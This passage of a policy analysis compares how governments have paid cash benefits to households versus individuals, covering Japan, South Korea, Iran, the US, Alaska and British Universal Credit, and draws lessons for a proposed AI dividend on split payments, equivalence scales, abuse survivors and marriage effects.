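| United States, 2020–21 | A sum for each adult and child, less on high incomes | For joint filers, usually the one account on their tax return |
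| Alaska, since 1982 | An equal share for each eligible resident | Each adult who applies |
| Britain's Universal Credit | One award per couple, which falls as they earn more | One account that the couple choose |

Japan, Iran and the United States all calculated payments per person but put a couple's shares in one place. This combination is the most likely to mislead someone who hears that "everyone" will get a dividend, because each person is allotted a share but doesn't necessarily hold the money.

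### Paying the head of the household

In April 2020 Japan's government decided to give every resident ¥100,000, about $930, to help with the pandemic. Each municipality posted a form to the head of every household on its resident register, listing everyone registered at the address. The head returned the form with the details of one bank account. A family of four received ¥400,000 in that account, and the three members other than the head had no separate claim to the money.

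The government budgeted about ¥146 billion, a little over 1 percent of the total, to deliver ¥12.7 trillion. This was cheap, but delivery was slow in some places. Household heads could also apply online, and they typed in the details themselves, so officials had to check the entries against the register by hand. Several cities stopped taking online applications and told people to apply by post.

According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which ran the scheme, everyone on a municipal register on 27 April 2020 qualified. Short-term visitors and people in the country illegally did not, because municipalities don't register them. People whose old registration had lapsed could still qualify by registering after that date. This helped homeless people in principle, but they needed an address to register and had to know about the offer.

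The harder problem was how to pay people who had fled a violent home without updating the register, often because a new entry could help the abuser find them. The abuser, as household head, would have received their money. The ministry therefore let them claim for themselves, and for anyone who had fled with them, from the municipality where they now lived. Once they had claimed, the old municipality would not pay their shares to the head, even if he applied. The ministry told applicants that the old municipality would learn of the claim but not of their current address.

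They had to prove their situation with a court protection order, with a certificate from a women's consultation office or another recognised body, or by having moved their registration after 27 April under the restrictions that stop an abuser from looking it up. At first only public bodies could issue the certificates. Five days after its first instructions, the ministry let private support groups issue them too, because some victims had gone only to a private group for help. People who could not apply themselves could use a representative, and the ministry confirmed that minors could qualify.

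The ministry's exception to the household rule was a serious but hurried repair, and it left two gaps. It covered only people who had left and were living on separate finances, so a wife still living with a controlling husband could not use it. The timing could also work against people who had fled. According to the ministry, they had to notify their new municipality by the date of payment, while the head of household could apply as soon as his form arrived.

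Later Japanese schemes dealt with the second gap but required more evidence. When the government gave ¥100,000 to each low-income household, Tama City, in western Tokyo, told people who had fled abuse that they could claim even if their old household had already received the money, as long as they had a protection order and met the income test. For a 2023 payment of ¥50,000 per child, the Children and Families Agency said that a parent who had fled might be able to stop the payment to the other parent. If the money had already gone out, the parent who had left might still qualify for the single-parent version, for instance after a divorce or a protection order. In these cases the state may pay twice for the same people, which seems reasonable if it spares a victim from having to ask her husband for the money.

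Iran also paid a regular income through heads of household. In late 2010 the government cut its subsidies for fuel and bread and began to pay 455,000 rials a month for each person, then about $45. The head of the household, usually the husband or father, registered the family, and everyone's money went into the head's bank account. At first the payments were worth more than a quarter of the median family's income. Banks had opened millions of new accounts beforehand, so few families missed out because they lacked one. Iran's large Afghan population was not eligible. A wife who moved out without divorcing generally stayed on her husband's file until officials agreed to separate it. Sending the monthly credits cost little, but officials had to keep the register of heads and dependants up to date for as long as the payments lasted. They would have to do the same for a permanent AI dividend.

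### South Korea changes the account holder

South Korea paid by household in May 2020 but had stopped doing so by the next year. The first payment ranged from 400,000 won for a person living alone to 1 million won for a household of four or more. The household head applied, usually through a credit card company, and the money appeared as credit on the head's card. A spouse or adult child could spend it only by borrowing the card or asking the head to pay. The government used the card companies' existing systems to pay quickly, and nearly every household had its money within about a month.

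Officials used the resident register and health insurance records as of the end of March to decide who was in each household. A couple at two addresses counted as one household if one was the other's dependant for health insurance. This rule grouped many separated couples together, and people who were divorcing complained that an estranged spouse had collected their share. The government had to let them appeal at local offices, where staff could review evidence of the separation and pay each spouse separately.

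In September 2021 the government paid 250,000 won per person instead. Each adult applied in their own name and received the money on their own card, and household heads applied only for minors. A family of four was still entitled to 1 million won, so the main change for them was who received it.

Eligibility still depended on the household. The government excluded roughly the richest 12 percent, based on each household's health insurance premiums, with an allowance for two-earner couples. More than 300,000 people appealed, many over how officials had counted their premiums or family members. Separate accounts had ended the dispute over who collected the money, but officials still had to decide who lived with whom. In 2025 South Korea again let each adult apply individually, this time for shopping coupons. The first round went to everyone, with more for poor people, and the second excluded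 the top tenth by household premiums.

### One payment per tax return

The United States has no population register, so it used tax returns to make its pandemic payments. In the first round, in spring 2020, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) paid $1,200 for each adult and $500 for each young child, with less for people on high incomes. Congress gave federal agencies about $410 million to deliver roughly $270 billion. The delivery cost, about 0.15 percent of the total, was much lower than Japan's because the IRS already had records of most people's incomes, children and bank details.

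A couple who had filed jointly got one payment of $2,400, normally into the account on their latest return, which could be from 2018. If they had since separated, the money still went to the account they had used together, or a cheque in both names went to their old address. For tax purposes, the law treated each spouse as having received half, even if one had kept it all. A spouse who got nothing could ask the IRS to trace a missing payment, but if it had gone to the account or address on the return, she generally had to recover her half from her ex, through a divorce court if necessary.

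Joint returns affected eligibility too. In the first round, a citizen who filed jointly with a spouse who had no Social Security number usually got nothing. Congress reversed this in December 2020 and let those couples claim the missing money.

People with too little income to file a return were the largest group at risk of missing out. The IRS built a web form for them and in September 2020 wrote to about 9 million people who might be owed money. Those without a bank account got a cheque or a prepaid card, and some people threw the cards away because they came in plain envelopes from an unfamiliar company. Government auditors found that about 1.1 million payments had gone to people who had died. The payments still went better than aid that required checking each applicant's circumstances. The politician Andrew Yang, whose case for a basic income appears in Stanford HAI's *Universal Basic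 Income to Offset Job Losses Due to Automation* (2021), pointed to a $46.5 billion fund for American renters that still had 89 percent of its money eight months later.

An AI dividend that copied the pandemic payments would go to the same bank accounts. Americans file around 54 million joint tax returns a year, and each usually lists one bank account for two adults. To pay every adult separately, the government would need a second account for as many as 54 million couples. It already has some of these, such as those of people on Social Security, but it would have to collect the rest, and a controlling partner could fill in the form for both.

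### Alaska pays whoever applies

Alaska pays its oil dividend to individuals. Between January and March each year, every adult who wants the dividend files their own application, stating that they lived in Alaska throughout the previous calendar year and intend to stay. Parents apply for their children. The state pays each adult applicant by direct deposit or cheque. Marital status doesn't matter, so the state doesn't need to find out who lives together. Couples who separate may need to update their bank details, but they don't have to report the separation.

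The main weakness is the application. People who miss the deadline normally lose that year's money, and homeless people, people in remote villages and people in a crisis are the most likely to miss it. Newcomers wait at least a full calendar year, and the state excludes people who were in prison for a serious offence. Anyone the state refuses can ask for an informal review, then a formal hearing, and then go to court. These disputes are about where someone lived, not which spouse should get the money.

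Processing applications costs Alaska about $8 million a year for over 600,000 dividends, or around $13 each. That is about 0.4 percent of the 2022 dividend of $3,284 and 1.3 percent of the 2025 dividend of $1,000, using the amounts listed in the U.S. Senate bill to create Sanders's fund. An AI dividend of $6 a year, which might come from OpenAI's 5 percent stake, would not cover the cost of Alaska's method.

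### Britain's single payment

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. It combined six older benefits and tax credits, which often went to different partners in a couple, into one monthly payment. Couples who live together must claim jointly, and by default the money goes into one account, which can be a joint account or either partner's own. According to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament, the Department for Work and Pensions encourages couples to name the main carer's account.

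In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), the MP Ruth George said that under the old system a family with two children might have received about £500 towards rent, £500 for the children (paid to the main carer) and £500 for whoever made the main claim. Under Universal Credit, she said, all £1,500 goes to one person. PoliticsHome's *Universal Credit payment system putting domestic abuse victims at risk, say MPs* reported that a survivor of abuse told the same committee her partner would wake up to find £1,500 in his account.

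Kit Malthouse, then the responsible minister, told the committee that a single payment mimics the world of work and lets a family see its budget in one place. When an MP replied that many couples have two wages, he said that only 2 percent of married couples and 7 percent of cohabiting couples keep their finances completely separate. Howard, Bennett and Stephenson (2021), writing for the Women's Budget Group, a network that analyses economic policy, traced those figures to a 2008 survey of couples with children, who pool more than other couples do. In a 2012 survey, 49 percent of British couples pooled all their money and managed it jointly, and another 15 percent pooled some of it. Malthouse was probably right that few couples keep their finances completely separate, but about half don't pool everything. Howard and colleagues also point out that couples can pool two payments as easily as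 one.

Ministers have also said that most of the money goes to women. In 2019 the DWP checked the names on the accounts of 120,000 couples and could identify the holder's sex in 60 percent of cases. Of those holders, 59 percent were women. So about 35 percent of all the couples were paid into a woman's account, 25 percent into a man's, and 40 percent into an account whose holder's sex was unknown. Universal Credit therefore paid the man in at least about a quarter of these couples, though it doesn't generally do so.

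### Asking for a split

Regulation 47(6) of the Universal Credit payment rules already lets officials pay the whole award to either partner, or split it between them in any proportion, when this is in the interests of the couple, a child or a severely disabled person one of them cares for. DWP's *Alternative Payment Arrangements (APAs)* lists split payments as one of three exceptions for people who can't manage the normal payment and risk financial harm. Staff must consider a split when a claimant reports financial or domestic abuse.

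Hardly any Universal Credit claimants have had split payments. *Universal Credit split payments given to only 20 claimants* (Preece, 2019) reported 20 across the UK, and none in Scotland, when nearly 1.3 million people were on the benefit. That count is old, and the DWP now publishes monthly figures in an online database. When an MP asked for recent totals on payment exceptions, a minister's written answer, *Universal Credit* (Timms, 2026), referred the MP to that database.

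Evidence from survivors and the charities that help them suggests that the number is so low because the people who most need a split can't safely ask for one, rather than because few couples need one. The Women's Budget Group's *Universal Credit and Financial Abuse* (2018) notes that a claimant must disclose the abuse, which many survivors are reluctant to do, and that the split may make the abuse worse. Women's Aid, a domestic violence charity, found that 85 percent of women in abusive relationships thought that applying would provoke more abuse, according to The Independent. Hadfield's *Universal Credit and domestic abuse*, a July 2026 report for the advice charity Citizens Advice, still listed the problem first among six. A request alerts the abuser, who may take it as a sign that the victim plans to leave.

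Malthouse called split payments "a bit of a sideshow" compared with getting victims specialist help, and he worried that an abuser might force the recipient to hand over the money. George replied that, according to witnesses, requesting a split payment made things worse, not receiving one. That is a reason to make split payments the default, so that no one has to request them.

A claimant who does ask may still get the wrong split. Neil Couling, the official in charge of Universal Credit, told the committee that splits existed mainly for families where one partner drank the money, and that staff would typically divide it 80:20 or 90:10 in favour of the main carer. Later guidance directs the larger part to the partner with childcare. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Judicial Review Pre-Action Protocol Letter Before Claim* (2026), a template for welfare advisers, covers a severely disabled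 person with no children to look after, whose partner gets half the money but pays none of the bills. The DWP refuses to change the proportions. The group argues that this is unlawful, because the regulation allows any proportion and guidance can't narrow it.

The claimant has no right of appeal against the decision. The only remedy is judicial review, in which a court decides whether the department acted lawfully, and this is a slow and expensive way to establish who pays for the electricity. It costs an Alaskan less to dispute a decision about a dividend.

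Administrative work has also kept split payments rare. In 2018 staff prepared each one by hand, and Couling said the department had not automated them because there were so few. Preparing many more by hand would have undone the savings from automatic payment. The department's reasoning is somewhat circular, because requiring people to ask for a split keeps the numbers low.

Couling and Malthouse raised two further difficulties that come from how Universal Credit sets the amount. Once the DWP has calculated an award, no portion is set aside for the children or the rent, so any split needs a formula. The award also changes each month with the couple's earnings, and Malthouse feared that couples would argue repeatedly over the division. Neither difficulty would apply to a flat dividend paid to each person, because the payment would not need splitting or change with earnings.

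### Scotland's unfinished plan

Scotland's attempt to split Universal Credit shows that changing a household payment can be difficult once its computer system is running. The Scottish government has wanted to split the benefit by default since it gained some powers over it in 2016, and in 2018 the Scottish Parliament voted to make the government propose rules for automatic splits. The DWP said, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that this would probably need significant re-engineering. Scotland can't make the change alone because, as Howard and colleagues explain, its ministers share the power over payments with the UK government, which runs the computer system and can decide what is practical and when.

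The detailed plan went to the DWP in October 2023. Somerville (2024), a letter from Scotland's social justice secretary to a parliamentary committee, sets out how the money would divide after the housing and childcare parts had been allocated:

| Couple | Partner 1 | Partner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No children, caring duties or serious health limits on work | 50% | 50% |
| Partner 1 is a carer, no children | 60% | 40% |
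| Partner 1 has a serious health limit on work, no children | 70% | 30% |
| Partner 1 is the main carer of one child | 70% | 30% |
| Partner 1 is the main carer of two or more children | 80% | 20% |

In the £1,500 example, if £500 is for rent, the main carer of two children would get £800 of the remaining £1,000 and the other partner £200. The formula gives money to the person likely to spend it on the children, but officials must establish who the main carer is, and couples who disagree about that have a new reason to argue.

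Scottish officials consulted survivors, who mostly supported the plan. Some feared that switching existing couples to split payments could set off abuse, so the government considered applying the change only to new claims. It also expected to let couples keep a single payment if they preferred. That would help couples who have only one bank account, but a controlling partner could insist on opting out. The Scottish government must pay for any system changes, training and administration.

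*Social Security subject profile* (Kidner, 2026), a June 2026 briefing for the Scottish Parliament, lists the plan to split payments among the unfinished aims from 2016 and 2017. The two governments were still working on the design. A month later Hadfield was urging the DWP to finish assessing the plan's effects. Scottish claimants can choose to be paid twice a month and to have their rent paid to the landlord, according to CPAG's *Universal credit Scottish choices*, but they can't choose a split in the same way. For the rest of Britain, Timms (2024), in *Universal Credit*, ruled out making separate payments the default.

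Efforts to let couples receive a benefit in two bank accounts have taken ten years, partly because two governments share the job. A country starting a new dividend would not have that problem, but it would face the same expense if it began with one account per couple and later added a second.

### When a couple separates

A government making a one-off payment to households needs to know who belongs to each household on only one date. If it pays a dividend every year or every quarter, it also has to find out about each separation, and the weeks before it does are hardest on whoever left with nothing.

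Under Universal Credit, the partner who leaves makes a new claim as a single person and normally waits five weeks for the first payment. SPICe, the Scottish Parliament's research service, lists this wait among the policies that reduce the help available to people who have left an abuser. The DWP will lend an advance, which the claimant repays out of later payments. Hadfield found that if a couple was overpaid while together, the DWP can take the debt out of the survivor's new single payments, even if the abuser caused it. The DWP can waive such debts, but this can take a long time. A survivor who still owns part of a house or savings that she can't access may also lose some or all of her benefit, because it shrinks once someone has more than £6,000 and stops at £16,000.

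Women who leave abusive partners often lose their wages at the same time. In evidence to the House of Commons in 2018, one survivor said that going to a refuge outside her area meant giving up her job. A dividend paid in her name into her own account would continue without a new claim. If it went into a shared account, she would need to change the bank details before the next payment date, so an agency that pays individuals should let them do this quickly and without notifying anyone else at the address.

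### Who owns the money in the account

The name on an account settles who can withdraw the money. It doesn't settle who owns it.

Nine American states, including California and Texas, have community property law, under which most of what either spouse earns during the marriage belongs to both equally, even if it is kept in one spouse's account. Gifts and inheritances to one spouse normally stay separate. An AI dividend is neither a wage nor quite a gift, so judges would have to decide whether it was shared or separate property unless Congress or the states specified. Most other states let a divorce court divide what the couple built up during the marriage fairly, though not necessarily equally. English judges also have wide discretion. In Japan, each spouse owns what they acquire in their own name, but on divorce either can ask for part of the wealth the couple accumulated together.

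Suppose partner A saves a $1,030 dividend each year for ten years while partner B spends theirs. A then has $10,300 and B has nothing. If the dividends are community property in California, A owes B $5,150 at the divorce. That looks perverse if A was saving to get away from B. But individual payment still lets A use the money for a deposit and rent long before a court divides what remains, and courts don't usually make someone repay reasonable living costs.

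A dividend can be seized to pay debts. In the first round of American pandemic payments, the IRS withheld money from parents who owed child support. It also withheld money from some of their spouses, who owed nothing, and in 2020 had to send about 50,000 of them their share. Paying spouses separately would have made this mistake much harder to make. In most states, private creditors with a court judgment could seize the first payment from a bank account, but Congress protected the second. Japan's parliament passed a law that barred creditors from seizing any of its ¥100,000 payment. Alaska protects only a fifth of its dividend from ordinary creditors, and less from claims such as child support.

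In California, a creditor can generally collect one spouse's debts, including those from before the marriage, from the couple's community property. But the law protects the other spouse's earnings from those premarital debts if the earnings are kept in an account the indebted spouse can't withdraw from and aren't mixed with other community money. Who has access to the account can therefore affect whether a creditor can take the money. A dividend would need its own rule to get the same protection, because this one covers only earnings.

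A national law can override these local ones. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that a California court could not give a railroad worker's former wife part of his federal pension, because Congress had barred anyone from transferring those benefits. Congress could write a similar bar if it wanted an AI dividend to belong to only one person. It would then have to decide whether to make an exception for child support. Without that exception, a parent could live on a large dividend and pay nothing towards the children.

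### Dividends on shares in one person's name

A government that gave people shares in AI companies, instead of cash from a public fund, would have to choose between individuals and households twice, once for the shares and once for the income. A company pays its dividend to whoever is on its register of shareholders on a set date, regardless of whether the holder is married or a spouse has a claim.

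State law may then treat the share and the dividend differently. Suppose A receives a share from the government and a court treats it as a gift to A alone. In California, the dividends also belong to A alone. In Texas, the share is still A's, but dividends paid during the marriage belong to both spouses. Two people with identical AI shares could have different rights to the income because they live in different states.

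In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by setting up corporations, and most eligible people received 100 shares each in a regional one. Holders generally can't sell the shares or pledge them for a loan, and creditors can't seize them. But family courts can transfer shares in a divorce, separation or child support case, as long as the new holder is also a Native or a descendant of one. So a government can ban the sale of shares and still let courts transfer them.

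A government could instead forbid every transfer, as some proposals for basic capital would. Divorce courts could still take the shares into account by giving the other spouse more of the house or savings, unless the law ruled that out too. If a couple had nothing else to divide, each partner would keep the shares registered to them, so if the scheme had registered both partners' shares to one of them, the other could not get theirs.

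## How much to pay people who live together

A government that pays each partner into their own account still has to decide how much each should get. It could pay each member of a couple less than it pays a single person, because people who live together share rent and heating.

Most campaigners for a basic income oppose adjusting payments for family size. Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues (2013), in *Basic Income*, an anthology of research, describe the usual proposal as a payment to every woman, man and child, whatever the size of their family. The position isn't unanimous, since the anthology also has a chapter by Luis Sanzo and Rafael Pinilla on a household basic income.

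### What a second adult costs

An equivalence scale is a set of weights that makes the incomes of households of different sizes comparable. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, uses the OECD-modified scale, which it sets out in *Equivalised income* (2021). The first adult counts as 1, every other person aged 14 or over as 0.5, and every younger child as 0.3. Dividing a household's income by the sum of these weights gives its equivalised income. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, describes this as the income that would give a chosen reference household the same quality of life. With Eurostat's weights, the reference household is one adult living alone.

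Suppose the government pays every adult $12,000 a year. A couple gets $24,000, and their weights add up to 1.5. Dividing $24,000 by 1.5 gives $16,000, so each partner lives about as well as someone living alone on $16,000, while a single person gets $12,000.

To give a single person and a couple the same standard of living from a total of $36,000, the government would divide the money by 2.5, the sum of their weights. The single person would get $14,400. The couple would get one and a half times as much, $21,600, or $10,800 each.

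The case for equalising payments is strongest for people who have nothing else to live on. In 2025 the US government's poverty guideline was $15,650 for one person and $21,150 for two. With $12,000 per adult, the couple is $2,850 above the line and the single person is $3,650 below it. With the equalised amounts, which cost the government the same in total, the couple is still $450 above the line and the single person is only $1,250 below it.

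The single people who gain include many who didn't choose to live alone, such as widows and people who have just left a violent partner. In the invented couple, A would have $18,000 a year after moving out if dividends were equal, and $20,400 at the single rate. Campaigners often say that individual payment helps people to leave, and separate accounts do, but equal amounts give the person who leaves less than household-based amounts would, as long as the agency learns of the separation quickly.

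Other scales give other figures. The OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation that gave the modified scale its name, uses the square root of the number of people in the home for its own income statistics, which makes a couple 1.41. Ireland's official scale counts a second adult as 0.66, and the American poverty guidelines imply about 0.35. Each row of this table costs $36,000 for one single person and one couple:

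| Scale | Weight of the second adult | Single person | Couple | Couple's gain from living apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal payments) | 1.00 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| Irish national scale | 0.66 | $13,534 | $22,466 | $4,602 |
| OECD-modified | 0.50 | $14,400 | $21,600 | $7,200 |
| Square root | 0.41 | $14,912 | $21,088 | $8,736 |
| US poverty guidelines | 0.35 | $15,319 | $20,681 | $9,957 |

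### How far to trust the weights

The weights are less scientific than they look. In *Equivalisation (once again)*, Doorley, Duggan and colleagues (2025) call the official scales "largely ad-hoc". The Irish scale follows the ratios between Irish welfare payments in the mid-1980s, so a government that used it to set a new payment would mostly be copying those old ratios.

Economists can instead estimate the weights from what households buy. One method uses Ernst Engel's nineteenth-century observation that richer households spend a smaller share of their money on food. If a single person with $16,000 and a couple with $25,000 both spend a fifth of their money on food, economists using this method treat them as equally well off and give the second adult a weight of about 0.56. Doorley and colleagues applied this method, and one that covers all spending, to Irish surveys from 1987 to 2015. They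 mostly got weights between 0.50 and 0.60, close to the OECD-modified scale.

But a household's total spending partly reflects its tastes, and surveys don't measure it exactly. When Doorley and colleagues corrected for this, they estimated a far lower weight for a second adult, particularly in recent years. If the lower figures are right, equal payments favour couples even more than the example suggests. The choice of scale also affects official poverty statistics. The share of Irish children in poverty in 2015 was 17.7 percent with the OECD-modified scale and 8.8 percent with one of the scales Doorley and colleagues estimated.

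Another problem is that researchers often estimate these scales by comparing single people with couples, which works only if people want the same things before and after they move in together. *It's complicated* lists this as one of two common assumptions in research on households. If someone starts cooking at home because they enjoy cooking for two, the data will make it seem that they saved money on food by sharing a kitchen.

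The scales are also based on the assumption that everyone in a home has the same standard of living. Suppose A and B have $60,000 between them, including both dividends. On the OECD-modified scale, each of them lives like a single person with $40,000. If B controls the money and A gets only 30 percent of what the couple consumes, A lives like a single person with about $24,000 and B like one with $56,000. Cutting A's dividend because A shares a home would reduce A's income on account of savings that mostly go to B.

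### Living together on paper

If the scale is accurate, the extra money in the last column of the table does not make a couple who really separate better off. Under the OECD-modified rule, the couple gets $21,600 together and $28,800 apart, but they would spend the whole extra $7,200 on a second rent and a second set of bills.

A couple who only pretend to separate do much better. They collect $28,800 and pay one rent, so each of them lives like a single person with $19,200. The rule therefore gives couples a much stronger reason to lie about their living arrangements than to change them.

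Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2018), in *Basic income and the freedom to lead a good life*, accept that single people need more to escape poverty but still want everyone to receive the same amount. One reason is that governments can no longer find out cheaply who shares a home. When nearly all couples who lived together were married, officials could look them up in a register. Many couples now live together without marrying, and they also save money by sharing a home. Officials must either guess, which is unfair to some people, or investigate, which is intrusive and expensive. To decide whether two benefit claimants are a couple, British officials consider, among other things, whether they support each other financially and whether other people regard them as a couple.

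Some living arrangements would be hard to classify even with perfect information. One reader who replied to the economist John Quiggin's blog post on this question owned a house and rented out rooms, often to international students who left at short notice. These tenants save money by sharing a house, but they are not a family. If the lower rate applied only to couples, two friends sharing a flat would get $14,400 each, while a couple paying the same rent next door would get $10,800 each. If it applied to everyone who shares an address, the landlord would have to tell the government each time a student moved out.

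Van Parijs and Vanderborght's other objection is that lower rates for couples create a "loneliness trap". People who move in together lose money, so fewer do it. Those who stay apart miss out on each other's help and contacts, and the country needs more homes for the same population. Under the OECD-modified rule, two single people who move in together live exactly as well as before, because their payments fall by as much as they save by sharing. With equal payments they keep the savings, and each goes from living on $12,000 to living on the equivalent of $16,000. That is a real incentive to share a home, but it does little for people who have nobody to move in with, such as an 80-year-old widow living alone.

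Single people could need more even if both objections are right, and Van Parijs and Vanderborght's case doesn't depend on denying it. They suggest a basic income of about a quarter of a country's output per person, which was around $1,100 a month in the United States in 2014. People who now get more than that in benefits would keep the difference as a top-up, under the existing conditions. Officials could therefore still question a poor person living alone about who stays overnight. The plan would reduce the number of people officials have to investigate, mostly by sparing those with enough income to need no top-up.

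Paying a top-up to all single people, rich or poor, would bring back the original problem. On the OECD-modified scale, a single person on $12,000 would need another $4,000 to live as well as each member of a couple on $12,000 each. A couple could then gain $8,000 by claiming to live apart. On this scale, any rule that gives single people and couples the same standard of living pays a couple a quarter less than two single people, whether the government calls the difference a top-up for single people or a reduction for couples.

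### When one partner's earnings affect the other's

Quiggin's 2020 post *UBI* examined the same choice for Australia, which taxes people mostly as individuals but bases most benefits on household circumstances. He argued that a government has to look at taxes and benefits together, because someone thinking about a job cares how much of an extra dollar they keep after both. The share they lose is their effective marginal tax rate.

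He wrote that paying and taxing everyone as individuals leaves single people worse off than they are in Australia now. A single parent would get the same payment as a parent who stays at home with an employed partner. A retired couple with no other income would get twice as much as a single pensioner, whereas the Australian pension gives a single person more than half the couple's rate.

Taxing and paying households as units instead is bad for second earners. Suppose each person pays no tax on their first $20,000 and 40 percent on the rest. In one couple, B earns $100,000 and A is considering a part-time job that pays $20,000. If the government taxes them separately, A keeps all $20,000. If it taxes them jointly, with one allowance of $40,000, B's salary has already used up the allowance, so A's whole wage is taxed at 40 percent and the couple keeps only $12,000 of it.

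Once both partners are working, the couple pays $32,000 in tax under either system. While A stays at home, joint taxation saves them $8,000 a year. This saving is a subsidy to couples with one earner, and they lose it when A takes the job.

A joint income test on a dividend would have the same effect. Suppose the government pays the couple $21,600 and takes back 40 cents for every dollar either of them earns. B's $36,000 salary cuts the payment to $7,200. If A then takes a job paying $18,000, the couple loses the rest of the payment and is only $10,800 better off before A's tax and childcare. With equal payments and no income test, A's job wouldn't affect the dividend.

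Even a dividend paid to each adult separately could be worth less to a married person in the United States, where most married couples file one tax return. A person living alone on only a $12,000 dividend would owe no federal income tax on it. If Congress made the dividend taxable, as Alaska's is, the same $12,000 would add $2,640 to the tax bill of a couple in the 22 percent bracket. Exempting the dividend from tax would fix this. So would a flat tax, since everyone would pay the same rate on each extra dollar whether they filed jointly or alone. Widerquist and colleagues give the example of a $6,000 basic income with a flat tax of one third on all other income.

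Quiggin didn't settle the question. His proposal for a guaranteed income started from the Australian pension, and he was still working out how to turn it into a universal payment to households. The choice is easier for dividends because the money would come from AI companies. If a government doesn't need to take dividends back from people with other income, it has no reason to ask what their partners earn.

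### Break-ups in Seattle and Denver

Experiments that paid some families and not others might show if money affects whether couples stay together. The best-known evidence comes from Seattle and Denver, where the US government tested a negative income tax between 1970 and 1977. A family with no other income received a guaranteed sum, and the payment shrank as the family's earnings rose. The guarantee for a family of four ranged from $3,800 to $5,600 a year. If a couple separated, the mother and children still received a payment of their own.

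In *The Income Maintenance Experiments*, Cain separates two ways such a payment could affect a marriage. What he calls the price effect depends on how much more or less a couple would receive if they separated. The other effect comes from having more money, which could keep couples together by reducing the strain of poverty or help them part by making a second home affordable. An equal dividend for each adult has no price effect, because each partner gets $12,000 either way. The OECD-modified rule does have one, because a couple would receive $7,200 more by living apart.

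On this reasoning, the lowest payments in Seattle and Denver should have kept couples together. At the time, the main American welfare programme gave cash mostly to single mothers and almost nothing to two-parent families. The lowest plans paid a separated mother of two $3,200, about what welfare already gave her, so they added no financial reason to leave. They also paid couples who stayed together, which added a reason to stay.

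Lyle Groeneveld, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma, who analysed the results, found the opposite. In their 1983 final report, break-ups were 53 percent more common among white couples on the five-year plans than among similar couples who weren't paid, and 57 percent more common among Black couples. Hispanic couples showed no difference. Strangely, the lowest guarantee had the largest effect, an increase of 82 percent for white couples, compared with 14 percent at the highest guarantee. In *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution* (1980), Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan had already inferred that the experimental payments differed from ordinary welfare in ways other than money, and suggested that they were easier to get and carried less shame.

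The early results reached Congress in 1978, while it was considering President Carter's plan to give cash to poor families with two parents. Senators used them to challenge the plan, and critics of welfare were still citing them years later.

Cain and Wissoker (1988), in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the effect was close to nothing. Their changes were:

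- They separated cash from training. Many of the paid couples had also been offered job training, which could help a wife to support herself. With cash alone, break-ups were 14 percent more common than in the comparison group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With cash and training together, they were 38 percent more common.
- They used every year of the experiment, where the headline results had covered the first three. Couples who were going to separate anyway had a reason to do it while the payments lasted, and early break-ups in the paid group were partly offset by fewer later.
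- They allowed for couples who dropped out. About 20 percent of the comparison couples left the study, against 12 percent of those who received cash. Couples who are splitting up are more likely to stop answering surveys unless someone is paying them to continue. With this correction, the 14 percent fell to about 5 percent.

The last correction depends on guesses, because nobody knows how often the couples who dropped out separated. Cain and Wissoker assumed that comparison couples who dropped out were 25 percent more likely to separate than those who stayed, and that paid couples who dropped out were half as likely. Even before that correction, a 14 percent increase meant 57 break-ups a year per thousand couples instead of 50.

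Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, found a simpler explanation by looking at Seattle and Denver separately. In Seattle, paid couples were 7 percentage points more likely to separate. In Denver the gap was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, and in a similar experiment in Manitoba, Canada, it was about zero.

The Seattle groups weren't comparable to begin with. All the comparison families joined in December 1970, while half of the paid families joined between August and October 1971, when Boeing's near-collapse was pushing the city's unemployment rate to 14 percent. Paid families had lower earnings before they received anything, so the recession may be why more of them separated.

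This is fairly convincing, though the Denver result doesn't rule out a small effect. In Manitoba, paid couples were also happier with their marriages. After about two years, satisfaction was 12 points higher among wives and 7 points higher among husbands than in the comparison group. Even an increase in separations wouldn't clearly have been harmful, since some people leave marriages that are bad for them. Cain makes a similar point about adults, but adds that the effect on children could take many years to measure.

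Payments that stop when someone marries seem to affect when people marry more clearly than whether they ever do. America's first cash welfare programme, the Mothers' Pensions of the early twentieth century, supported poor mothers, who lost the money if they remarried. *The Incentive Effects of Cash Transfers to the Poor* (Aizer, Eli and Lleras-Muney, 2020) traced 16,000 applicants through their lives and found that the payments delayed marriage in the short run but had no long-run effect on it. That finding may not hold for a dividend with a lower rate for couples, because the dividend would last for life and the pensions did not. Such a dividend would most likely lead couples to marry later and more of them to keep two addresses. In Seattle and Denver, a few families made false claims about who lived with them to get larger payments.

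### Whether women would leave paid work

Feminist writers, several of them in Widerquist and colleagues' anthology, disagree about whether an individual income would help women. The sociologist Ann Orloff argues that a basic income does not promote gender equality. Women do most of the unpaid care and usually earn less, so in most couples the woman would be the one to use the money to cut her hours. She would rather governments paid for childcare and helped mothers to keep their jobs. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns thinks the effect would differ between women, with those who have little chance of a good job gaining income and security, while those with careers could lose if employers came to expect women to leave their jobs.

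Ailsa McKay sees a basic income as a way to stop tying people's rights to paid work, an arrangement that has always suited men better. Carole Pateman responds to the complaint that a basic income would let idle people live off workers. She points out that many husbands already live off their wives' unpaid work, and that people who make this complaint rarely mention them.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght count it as an advantage that a basic income would make it easier for anyone to work part-time or take a break from work. Orloff worries that mostly mothers would do so.

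The old experiments give some idea of the size of the effect. Riddell and Riddell recovered records that earlier researchers had left out, and found larger falls in work than the usual summaries report:

| Experiment | Change in wives' paid work per year | Change in husbands' paid work per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | 144 fewer hours (26%) | 123 fewer hours (8%) |
| Denver | 101 fewer hours (21%) | 173 fewer hours (10%) |
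| New Jersey | 86 fewer hours (36%) | 35 fewer hours (may be chance) |

In Manitoba and Denver, wives cut their working hours by two to three times as large a percentage as husbands did. In absolute hours, the difference was small in Manitoba, and husbands cut back more in Denver. The percentages are so different because few of the wives had full-time jobs to begin with. A wife who quits a ten-hour-a-week job may lose her only independent income, so the percentages are a better guide to what Orloff fears.

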